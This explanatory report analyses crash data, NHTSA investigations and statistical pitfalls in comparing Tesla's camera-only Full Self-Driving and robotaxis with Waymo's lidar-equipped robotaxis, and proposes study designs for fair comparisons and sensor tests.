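The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, had eliminated the problem of glare. The agency has since added six more recent incidents to its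 review.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently finding all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

The investigation is good evidence that Tesla's cameras can fail in poor visibility, and so can the software meant to detect those conditions. Radar would probably have detected some of the vehicles ahead, but the older type that Tesla removed was poor at recognising stopped cars, so it might not have prevented every crash. NHTSA has not tested the same cars with radar, and Tesla might fix the defect by making the car slow down or return control to the driver earlier.

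The nine crashes are also not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in glare, fog or dust. People driving themselves crash in those conditions too, and the case does not show whether supervised Teslas crash more often.

NHTSA sent Tesla further questions on July 2, 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. According to *NHTSA Demands Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' Doc*, an article by the vendor Basenor, the agency asked for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Without the document's contents, the title is not evidence that Tesla's engineers found radar to be safer. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The case appears to still be open.

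### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

The third open case concerns cars that broke traffic laws with Full Self-Driving on. NHTSA opened it on October 7, 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The case covers 2,882,566 vehicles.

In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Other drivers reported cars crossing a double yellow line, turning into oncoming lanes or going straight from a turn-only lane.

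NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. A driver whose car has waited correctly at a red light has little reason to expect it to set off suddenly. The driver then has to notice the movement, realise that it is a mistake and brake, perhaps with a second or two left before the car reaches the cross traffic.

By December 2025 the count had risen to 80 violations, based on 62 driver complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four news stories, according to Electrek (2026). The case was apparently still at its preliminary stage early that month. Tesla missed the original January deadline for answering NHTSA's questions after asking for more time. The agency later extended one deadline to April 13 because of the volume of data. *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (NHTSA, 2026) records another extension on March 20.

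Lidar and radar would do little to help a car recognise a red light, because only cameras record colour. If a Tesla's camera recorded the red light clearly but the software misread it or applied the signal for another lane, the software was at fault. Lidar and radar might still help the car detect cross traffic and stop before a collision.

NHTSA has closed one other investigation, which covered nearly 2.6 million Teslas over a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. It found about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The crashes happened at low speed, mostly in parking areas, so they are little evidence of how well Full Self-Driving handles traffic.

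## What do Tesla's camera-only robotaxis add to the comparison?

Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, 24 of them in cars with no safety monitor aboard. Those driverless cars had about 12 crashes per million miles, perhaps three times Waymo's rate for crashes reported under the same federal rule. Most of the crashes were minor, and Tesla has not published enough mileage data to compare the two companies properly in any one city.

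### Why this is a closer match

Tesla and Waymo both carry paying passengers, operate in Austin and Miami, and decide where and when their cars drive themselves. Because the companies make that decision, the comparison avoids a problem with Tesla's customer data, in which drivers choose when to switch on driver assistance. Tesla has certified its Model Y robotaxis as Level 4 in Texas and reports their crashes under the same rules as Waymo. Its robotaxi service opened days after the current version of the Standing General Order took effect, so only Waymo's reports since then are comparable.

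The services still differ in who else can intervene. At first, every Tesla robotaxi carried a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). TechSpot says these monitors have a kill switch. Tesla began removing them on January 22, 2026, but only 14 of its 31 active cars ran without one in June, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's ride-hailing cars still have human drivers, so they belong with supervised driver assistance.

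The size of the fleet is uncertain too. Electrek counted 16 Teslas active in Austin over one week in June, using data from Robotaxi Tracker. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* that the same website listed 143 there in August. The fleet had grown, but the second figure may also include cars that nobody saw on the road that week. Multiplying either number by a typical daily distance would give a poor estimate of mileage.

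### What happened in the crashes

Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes until May 2026, when it released all 17 it had filed through March. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the crashes by who or what caused the contact. Every Tesla involved had a safety monitor aboard.

| | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Another road user hit the Tesla** | 8 | An SUV crept into a Tesla waiting at a red light; a pedicab clipped a mirror |
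| **The Tesla made contact while driving itself** | 7 | A metal chain, a utility pole, a trailer hitch, two kerbs, a parked tow truck, a dog |
| **A remote operator drove into something** | 2 | A metal fence, a construction barricade |

Six of the Teslas were standing still, and the average speed was below 6 mph. Two crashes caused minor injuries. In one, a remote operator drove a Tesla into the fence at 8 mph. In the other, an SUV hit a Tesla from behind as it crept forward at 2 mph to yield, and the monitor later sought medical evaluation. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* attributes the second crash to the SUV's driver but raises the possibility that overly cautious driving by the Tesla contributed.

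The collisions with fixed objects are the most relevant to the argument about sensors. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped, which is plausible for a car reversing into a pole at 1 mph. The collision with a chain is a weaker example, because Waymo's cars have also hit chains and gates despite having lidar and radar. A Tesla hit another chain in Dallas in May 2026. Tesla doesn't say in its descriptions whether the software failed to detect the objects or misjudged the clearance.

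CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* also mentions cars driving on the wrong side of the road and braking erratically, neither of which counts as a crash by itself.

### Crashes under remote control

As of September 2026, remote operators had been driving in five of the 43 crashes, according to Motorhead. In at least four, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. One Model Y got stuck on a dead-end road in Houston in May, and the operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026).

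These crashes are weak evidence of how well the cameras and software drive, but they are part of the service's safety record. Tesla marked its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five reports, and in two it did not list a remote operator in the driver field. A researcher using only the coded fields would wrongly attribute a person's mistake to the software. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

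*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however good the operators were, because a takeover without a crash produces no crash report. Tesla has not published the total number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they end in a crash.

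### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

The best-known figures on Tesla's robotaxis date from February 2026, when the company had reported 14 crashes. Fortune (2026) gives its distance as about 700,000 paid miles through November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. The crash rate was therefore

14 / 0.8 = 17.5 per million miles, or one per 57,000 miles

With so few crashes, chance has a large effect. If crashes are independent and the risk per mile is constant, the count follows a Poisson distribution. A fleet that averages 7.65 crashes over this distance has a 2.5% chance of having 14 or more. One that averages 23.5 has a 2.5% chance of having 14 or fewer. These two averages are the limits of the 95% confidence interval:

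7.65 / 0.8 ≈ 9.6 per million miles

23.5 / 0.8 ≈ 29.4 per million miles

The interval does not account for errors in the mileage. TechSpot put the total at roughly 500,000 miles in November, when there had been nine crashes. That gives 18 crashes per million miles, or 13 if the distance was 700,000 miles. "Paid miles" may also exclude driving without a passenger, yet at least nine of the 17 crashes through March happened with no passenger aboard. If empty driving added 50% to the distance, the early rate would fall from 17.5 to 11.7 crashes per million miles. The crash count has also changed, because Tesla's later files include a fifteenth crash from January, the one involving the construction barricade.

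### Comparing the early figures with human drivers

News reports compared the early rate with several estimates for human drivers. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) put it at nearly four times the human rate, and Fortune also gave a figure of eight times.

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla's robotaxi rate relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| **"Minor collision", by Tesla's definition** | 229,000 | 4.0 times |
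| **Police-reported crash** | 500,000 | 8.8 times |
| **The same, adjusted for unreported crashes** | 200,000 | 3.5 times |

These comparisons count different kinds of crash on each side. At least seven of the 14 robotaxi crashes almost certainly fell short of the 8 km/h change in speed that Tesla requires to count a crash as a minor collision: three touched only a mirror, one involved a dog and one a motor scooter, and in two the car reversed into something at 1 or 2 mph. If only four of the 14 qualified, the robotaxis would have had one minor collision per 200,000 miles, close to Tesla's human benchmark.

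The comparison with police records has a similar fault, because few people would call the police about a clipped mirror. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, as IIHS found in its study, about three would remain, or one per 265,000 miles. The 95% interval for that rate runs from one per 91,000 miles to one per 1.3 million, which includes both police-based benchmarks in the table.

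The units may differ as well. If the 500,000-mile figure is the distance per crash rather than per vehicle involved, and the average crash involves 1.7 vehicles, a human-driven car is in a police-reported crash about every 294,000 miles.

The early figures therefore do not show that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four or eight times as often as human drivers. They also provide no evidence that the cars were safe without supervision, because a safety monitor was aboard throughout and may have prevented other crashes.

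### After the monitors left

The first crashes without a monitor appear in the federal files for May 2026. Motorhead counts three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September, eight times the total three months earlier, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Chinese report on the company's results. These figures allow a rough comparison over time:

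| | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With monitors, to mid-January 2026** | 14 | 0.8 | 17.5 (9.6 to 29.4) |
| **Driverless, to the end of June 2026** | 6 | 0.25 | 24 (8.8 to 52) |
| **Driverless, July to September 2026** | 18 | 1.75 | 10.3 (6.1 to 16.3) |
| **All driverless** | 24 | 2 | 12 (7.7 to 17.9) |

Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than mileage, but in Tesla's totals, the driverless cars' crashes rose fourfold in the third quarter while their cumulative distance rose eightfold. This improvement could be due to chance. If the crash rate were constant, six or more of the 24 crashes would fall in the first eighth of the miles about 7% of the time.

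There is also no clear sign that removing the monitors raised the crash rate, but this is weak evidence that the monitors made no difference. Tesla probably removed them first where it expected the cars to do well, and it expanded to new cities during the same period. As of July, its cars had not yet driven on faster roads without a monitor.

One of the 24 driverless crashes caused an injury that needed hospital treatment. It appears to be a September crash in Dallas, in which a Model Y carrying two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks. One rider reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

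### The Cybercab

The Cybercab, which entered service on September 3, 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard can take over in the usual way. Loynds reports that Tesla at first stopped the service at 11 p.m. but now offers robotaxi rides around the clock in all its cities. The night hours matter for comparing sensors because cameras lose more accuracy in the dark than lidar does.

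Tesla reported eight Cybercab crashes in about two months. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. One hit a pothole at 5 mph, another drove off a kerb at 3 mph, and other vehicles ran into the remaining two. The other four crashes involved Cybercabs with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor. One of these crashes happened at 53 mph, and Tesla listed its effect on the people involved as unknown.

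Accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that led to hospital treatment, whereas Webtekno reports in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* that both injury crashes happened at higher speeds with a test driver. A Cybercab also lost a door panel in Philadelphia, where Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis. Lambert (2026) could not establish who was at fault in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*. Tesla has not published separate mileage for the Cybercab, so the vehicle's crash rate is not yet known.

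NHTSA's inquiry into the Cybercab concerns its legal certification, not its crashes or cameras. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA is examining whether Tesla certified the Cybercab by deciding that some federal standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. The agency is rewriting several of these standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, but says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. It sent Tesla 21 requests, with answers due by October 30.

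A second case began on October 9, when NHTSA started evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and reports no crashes. The agency must decide whether to grant the petition before investigating further.

### Can Waymo's rate be matched?

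Comparing Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates in Austin would require each company's crashes and miles there over the same months. The federal files contain the crashes, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records* lists them by city. Waymo's successive releases give its Austin mileage for each period, but Tesla has not published its driverless miles by city and month or said how far its cars drive empty.

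Waymo and Tesla can be compared more loosely across all cities. Alvarez counts 46 monthly reports from Waymo for June 2026 and 22 five-day reports submitted in July. If Waymo kept up the four million miles a week it reported in February, it drove about 17 million miles in June, almost all off freeways because it had suspended freeway rides until June 25. Its rate would then be about 4 crashes per million miles (95% interval 3.1 to 5.0), compared with 12 for Tesla's driverless cars.

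Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the cities and months differ, some of the five-day reports may describe July crashes, and Waymo's mileage had probably grown since February. Tesla's total may also include up to three crashes under remote driving, and without those three its rate would be 10.5. The threefold gap is therefore a reason to ask Tesla for better mileage data, but it doesn't show how much lidar contributes.

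The injury data show no clear difference between Tesla's robotaxis and Waymo's. Tesla had one injury crash in two million driverless miles, a rate of 0.5 per million miles with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 2.8. Waymo's rate across its five areas is 0.67. In Austin, Tesla had two injury crashes in its first 800,000 miles, a rate of 2.5 per million miles, compared with 0.52 for Waymo there. But a fleet with Waymo's Austin rate would still have about a 7% chance of two or more injury crashes over that distance. The person injured in each of Tesla's two crashes was probably the safety monitor, and driverless Waymos don't carry one.

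## Can robotaxis be fairly compared with supervised driver assistance?

The figures that companies publish now don't allow a fair comparison. Waymo's crash rate covers cars with no driver aboard, while Tesla's rate for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) covers cars with a person there to correct the software. With matching roads, hours and crash definitions, researchers could compare the two as whole systems, but they still could not tell whether lidar caused any difference in crash rates.

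### What each rate measures

A robotaxi's crash rate reflects its software and hardware, the limits its operator sets, and its remote staff. The rate may improve if the operator suspends service in a storm or a remote worker helps a car past roadworks. Passengers benefit from these measures, so their effect belongs in the rate, but the rate therefore does not measure the software alone.

A driver-assistance rate reflects both the software and the human who corrects it. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) therefore treat driver monitoring, the car's display and the driver's interventions as parts of the system under evaluation. Tesla agrees, and in its evidence for European regulators calls it "a fundamental mischaracterization" to judge the feature only by how it carries out manoeuvres.

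This makes it impossible to work out how the software would do alone. If the driver prevents a share p of the crashes that would otherwise happen, and the published rate is r, then

rate without the driver = r / (1 − p)

Tesla's rate for North America in 2025 was about 0.2 major collisions per million miles, which could mean any of the following:

| Share of crashes the driver prevents | Major collisions per million miles without the driver |
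|---|---|
| **None** | 0.2 |
| **50%** | 0.4 |
| **90%** | 2 |
| **99%** | 20 |

People driving Teslas themselves, with active safety features, had a rate of about 0.5. The published rate could therefore come from software that crashes less than half as often as these drivers or 40 times as often. Nobody has published the share of crashes that supervising drivers prevent. A driver can also cause a crash by taking over clumsily, but supervision probably makes the software look safer than it is.

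Crash rates with a safety driver may not predict crash rates without one. Chen and Shladover found that test cars with safety drivers in San Francisco crashed about as often as Ubers, but Cruise's driverless cars crashed almost four times as often. The test cars belonged to several companies, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the safety drivers.

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) recommends good practice for studies of automated vehicles' crash rates. According to the checklist, it is inappropriate to draw conclusions about driverless operation from miles in which a human could take over.

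### How road type can create a false advantage

Here is an invented example. Suppose that every driver and every system has 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 2.0 in cities. System A does 60% of its driving on freeways, and system B drives only in cities. Their overall rates are

A: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.1

B: 2.0

System A looks 45% safer than System B, although the two are equally skilled. A would look safer even if it were somewhat worse at driving. If its city rate were 2.6 instead of 2.0, its overall rate would be 1.34, still 33% below B's.

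This bias favours driver assistance in a comparison with Waymo, because 63% of the miles driven with Full Self-Driving are on highways, while Waymo's crash rate comparison covers only surface streets. Scanlon and colleagues describe three remedies: comparing the groups only on roads that both use, adjusting one group's rate to the other's mix of roads, or analysing each road type separately.

The adjustment can remove most of an apparent benefit. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined Tesla's reports on Autopilot from 2018 to 2021. Teslas on Autopilot appeared to crash 43% less often than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. But Autopilot did 93% of its miles on fast roads, compared with 30% for manual driving, and crashes were about twice as common per mile on other roads. With equal skill, the ratio of the two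 crash rates would have been

(0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2) / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2) = 0.63

The roads alone would therefore have made Autopilot look 37% safer. After adjusting for them, Goodall found an advantage of only 10%.

Road type explains much less of Tesla's recent result in Europe. According to figures from Tesla reported by the car website zecar, Full Self-Driving had no collisions in 41.9 million km on highways and 6 in 23.8 million km on other roads. People driving Teslas with active safety features had 88 in 429.3 million km and 368 in 514.5 million km. Tesla's headline is 5.2 times fewer collisions. At the manual rates, however, the distances driven with Full Self-Driving would have produced

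41.9 × 88/429.3 + 23.8 × 368/514.5 ≈ 25.6 collisions

The actual number was 6, or 4.3 times fewer. Chance is a bigger problem than road type, because with so few collisions the true figure could be from about 2 to 12.

Dividing roads into freeways and streets is still crude, because crash rates also depend on location. Human drivers have about 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta but 0.7 in Phoenix. Rates vary within a city too. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* describes a robotaxi service in San Francisco that began testing in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove mostly in busier areas, where the expected human crash rate was more than 30% above that average.

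### Other differences between the two rates

Weather could bias the comparison in either direction. Waymo's areas have little snow, which probably helps its crash rate, while Tesla's customers drive all over North America but can switch driver assistance off when a storm begins. The effect of time of day is equally uncertain, because the public figures do not show how much of each system's mileage is driven at night.

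Drivers' choices about when to use driver assistance probably bias the comparison in its favour. Suppose, as another invented example, that easy roads produce 1 crash per million miles and hard roads produce 5, whether the feature is on or off. If 90% of the miles driven with the feature are on easy roads, but only 50% of the miles driven without it are, the crash rates are 1.4 with the feature and 3.0 without it, so the feature looks 53% safer even though it prevents no crashes.

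The bias could also make driver assistance look less safe if people switch it on when they are tired and least able to supervise it. A robotaxi cannot leave an awkward junction to a human driver, although its operator can keep it away from that junction.

Crash rates also depend on who buys the car. Goodall estimated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11%. Nebot and Berrio Perez warn that the first people to use a new feature may be more attentive than later users.

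Drivers sometimes take over from driver assistance just before impact, which makes it harder to tell whether the driver or the feature caused the crash. Driverless cars do not have this problem. Tesla counts a crash against the feature if it was active within five seconds before impact, which probably favours the feature. A 30-second window may work against it by including mistakes that the driver made after taking control. A study would need video or detailed vehicle data to determine who caused each crash.

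Comparing crash rates can be meaningless when companies define crashes differently. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles counts any injury to anyone, while Tesla's rate of 0.2 major collisions per million miles counts only those in which its own car's airbags or other single-use restraints deploy. Comparing these rates directly would make supervised Teslas look 70% safer. Using injuries for both would bias the comparison towards robotaxis, because a supervised car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, while about half of driverless crashes involve an empty car.

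Vehicle age matters most when each company compares itself with human drivers, whose cars are older on average. Nebot and Berrio Perez calculate that Tesla's claim of being seven times safer falls to 1.7 times when compared with people driving Teslas with active safety features. Waymo's "82% fewer" and Tesla's "seven times fewer" therefore can't be compared directly, because the two companies used different groups of human drivers.

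Even a comparison within one company's fleet depends on how the company groups its cars. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that Tesla changed its past figures in January 2023. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles for manual driving with active safety features and 102.2 without them. In the revised reports, it combined the two groups and reported 101.6.

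That is surprising because the features are on by default, and an earlier survey found that drivers of other makes left 93% of such systems on. Autopilot looks 79% safer than manual driving in that quarter with the revised figure, and 56% safer with the original figure for cars with active safety features. Goodall suggested that Tesla might have used an unusual classification or left out some crashes, but could not tell which.

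Combining miles from different software versions can also skew the comparison in either direction. Older miles make a system look worse than it is now if it has improved, and better if a new release has introduced a fault. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 14 of Tesla's software uses a model about 30 times as large as version 12's, so a rate that combines the two versions describes neither accurately. Jang adds that a version may do well in one city and badly in another. Software trained mostly on Phoenix's streets, for example, might struggle at San Francisco's denser intersections.

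### The closest comparison in the public figures

The closest thing to a shared measure is the rate of crashes in which an airbag deploys in the company's own car. Waymo had about 0.05 of these per million miles. Tesla's Full Self-Driving had 0.34 major collisions per million miles on non-highway roads, an average of Tesla's three categories of such roads weighted by the miles driven on each. Tesla's supervised rate is therefore about seven times Waymo's.

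Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Tesla also counts collisions that triggered only other single-use restraints, such as seat-belt tensioners. If those were half of its major collisions, its airbag rate would be 0.17, still more than three times Waymo's. The human supervisor and the owner's choice of when to engage the feature probably make Tesla's rate look better.

The effect of location is unclear. People driving where Waymo operates have 1.06 airbag crashes per million miles, compared with 0.70 major collisions for people driving Teslas with active safety features on Tesla's mix of non-highway roads. Waymo may therefore drive in more dangerous places, but the higher rate may also reflect the older cars people drive there.

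These figures make it likely that Waymo's service has fewer severe impacts per mile than supervised Teslas do away from highways. They don't show how large the difference is, and they compare a company's whole service with the combined performance of software and millions of private drivers.

### Why a fair comparison would not isolate the sensors

Suppose Waymo's cars and supervised Teslas covered the same streets at the same hours, and Waymo's crashed less often. Lidar would be one possible reason, but there would be many others:

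- **Maps.** A detailed map can tell the car where a stop line is when a truck hides it.
- **Service area.** The operator may have excluded the junctions its cars handle worst.
- **Computing.** A more powerful computer can run larger networks or react sooner.
- **Training.** The companies use different data, simulators and definitions of good driving.
- **Remote help.** An agent may resolve a situation before it becomes dangerous.
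- **Company practice.** One company may drive more slowly near schools, clean its cameras more often or withdraw a faulty release sooner.

Data from more miles would measure the gap more precisely but would not explain it. Because the two companies differ in all these ways, the data would fit equally well whether lidar accounted for all of the gap or none of it.

These other factors can have a large effect. Cruise's and Waymo's fleets both had lidar, radar and cameras, but their crash rates differed widely.

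Comparing two driver-assistance features would remove one difference, because a human would supervise both. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a system from the carmaker Rivian with 11 cameras, five radars and a forward-facing laser sensor. If it were compared with Tesla's feature, the software, the cars and the owners would still differ.

Equal crash rates would not prove that lidar is useless either, because the camera-only cars might have been as safe only by driving more slowly. A study should therefore also record speed, delays and cancelled trips.

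### Can takeover rates replace crash rates?

Takeovers happen far more often than crashes, so a study can collect enough of them quickly. They also seem to show how the software would perform without a human driver. But it is hard to work out how many takeovers prevented a crash.

Suppose drivers take over once every 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times per million miles. At that rate, the software alone would have had 10 more crashes per million miles if one takeover in 100 prevented a crash, but only 0.1 more if one in 10,000 did.

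Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's software can prepare too late for a turn that requires several lane changes, or choose a route that is hard to follow in heavy traffic. One driver may take over to avoid missing the turn, while another lets the car take a longer route. Takeover rates, like California's disengagement reports, are therefore a poor way to rank companies.

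Takeovers are more useful for comparing two versions of the same software, with the same test drivers on the same routes. Engineers can then simulate what would have happened without each takeover and count only those that prevented a collision. The result depends on how realistically the simulation predicts the behaviour of other road users.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes regulatory monitoring, which gives a view of what happens in operation, from studies that relate crashes to distance driven, which provide stronger evidence for comparisons. Takeover reports are a form of regulatory monitoring, and collecting more of them doesn't produce a crash rate.

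Near misses are another substitute. Tesla reports that automatic emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often with Full Self-Driving than in manual driving. This suggests the cars get into fewer situations that require a sudden stop. However, the emergency braking and the driving software use the same cameras. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, both systems may fail to brake, and the near miss will not appear in the count.

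### Can road tests settle it?

Testers can remove many of the differences by sending both systems along the same route at the same time. They can also choose situations that matter for the sensors, such as an unlit crossing or a road facing the setting sun. But road tests are usually far too short to measure crash rates.

Tesla says its engineering cars drove 793,000 miles in tests in eight European countries without a major or minor collision caused by Full Self-Driving. A system that caused one such collision per million miles would still have a 45% chance of causing none over that distance. Tesla's engineering drivers were also aboard and may have prevented some collisions.

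Tesla also sent cars along fixed routes in six European cities and scored more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and crossings. It reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. The true rate of safety-critical events could still be as high as about one in 77,000 encounters. A car that meets dozens of traffic lights and crossings a day would have that many encounters within a few years. The cars passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so they failed about 77. How serious those failures were depends on whether the car hesitated or pulled out in front of someone.

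An independent laboratory could repeat such tests with both companies' cars and publish its scoring rules beforehand. On a closed track, with soft targets in place of people and cars, it could also let the software make mistakes without a driver intervening. The tests would show what each system can do in known situations, but not how often those situations arise on public roads, and they would not reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for.

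Cars must drive a very long distance to establish how often rare outcomes, such as fatal crashes, occur. Goodall cites Kalra and Paddock's calculation that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, a fatal crash rate equal to the national average.

### How to compare whole systems

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is the best starting point. It contains 15 recommendations on a study's validity, its transparency and the interpretation of its results. The working group that wrote it included researchers from universities, IIHS and insurers, but also from Waymo and Cruise, whose vehicles such studies evaluate. Most of the guidance is nonetheless ordinary good practice. An international standard on the same subject is in preparation.

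Scanlon and colleagues wrote the checklist for Level 4 systems and left the difficulties of a human in the loop outside its scope. It requires researchers to account for differences in crash reporting but only recommends accounting for differences in where and how the vehicles drive. A study that includes driver assistance would need stricter rules, because matching the driving is essential to that comparison.

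The checklist also advises researchers to make cautious assumptions that understate an automated system's safety when the data is uncertain. In a comparison of two companies, however, understating one company's safety makes the other look safer by comparison. Such a study should instead report results under both the assumptions that favor one company and those that favor the other.

A fair comparison of Waymo with supervised Teslas could work as follows:

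1. Before looking at the results, the researchers publish a precise question, such as whether Waymo's cars have fewer airbag crashes per mile than supervised Teslas on surface streets in Phoenix.
2. They choose a fixed period and record which software versions each company used.
3. Both companies supply their mileage by small area, type of road, hour and weather.
4. The researchers compare only places and conditions in which both systems drove enough miles, and weight the results to the same mix.
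5. They apply the same crash definition to both, count vehicles involved rather than crashes, and test how far the result depends on the takeover window.
6. They report crashes per million miles with confidence intervals, and repeat the analysis with people driving the same kinds of car in the same places.

Reporting crashes per mile avoids a problem with Tesla's preferred measure, miles per collision, which can make unequal safety improvements look equal. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, but adding another 250,000 miles to go from 750,000 to 1 million reduces it by only 25%.

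Publishing the research question before analysing the data makes it harder to run dozens of comparisons and report only the favourable ones. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, recommend this to both developers and outside researchers. As far as they know, only Waymo shares its mileage broken down by small area.

When mileage data is missing, researchers have sometimes substituted the number of crashes of a type that the technology should not affect. This method suits a feature such as automatic braking better than a system that does all the driving. The way a robotaxi brakes affects even how often other cars hit it from behind.

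This study would show which whole system crashes less often. It would not show whether driver assistance makes its owners safer, because owners would still choose when to use it. Tesla could test that by offering the feature free to randomly selected owners who don't have it, then comparing all their crashes with those of owners who did not get the offer. Counting every mile, including manual ones, would avoid both the bias from owners choosing when to engage the feature and the dispute over takeover windows.

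If the offer reduced major collisions by 20% overall, each group would need to drive about 900 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Tesla's customers drove the combined total, about 1.8 billion miles, with Full Self-Driving in about two months of spring 2026, so Tesla could easily run an experiment of this size.

### How to test the sensors

The clearest test would use identical vehicles with the same maps, computers, routes and remote staff, and remove one type of sensor from half of the vehicles. Engineers would have to retrain the software for each set of sensors, because switching off the lidar in a car whose software relies on it would make cameras look worse than they are.

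Testing lidar's effect by counting real crashes would be slow and hard to justify. If removing lidar doubled Waymo's injury crash rate, each group, with and without lidar, would have to drive about 37 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The cars without lidar would cause about 25 extra injury crashes in that distance. Safety drivers would reduce the danger, but they would also prevent some of the crashes the experiment was meant to count.

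Researchers can avoid this risk by replaying recorded drives in a simulator, with and without the lidar data. They should include ordinary trips as well as dangerous ones, to learn how often lidar matters as well as how it helps in selected emergencies. The same method can test radar, or lidar and radar together.

Waymo could run a camera-only version of its system in the background while the normal system drives. Whenever the two chose different actions, engineers could simulate both and record which led to a collision. Waymo drives four million miles a week, so the test would quickly cover a wide range of streets, including in darkness and rain, and the camera-only version would never control a car. Outside researchers would need access to the simulator and the data on disagreements, because Waymo has a commercial interest in showing that lidar is necessary.
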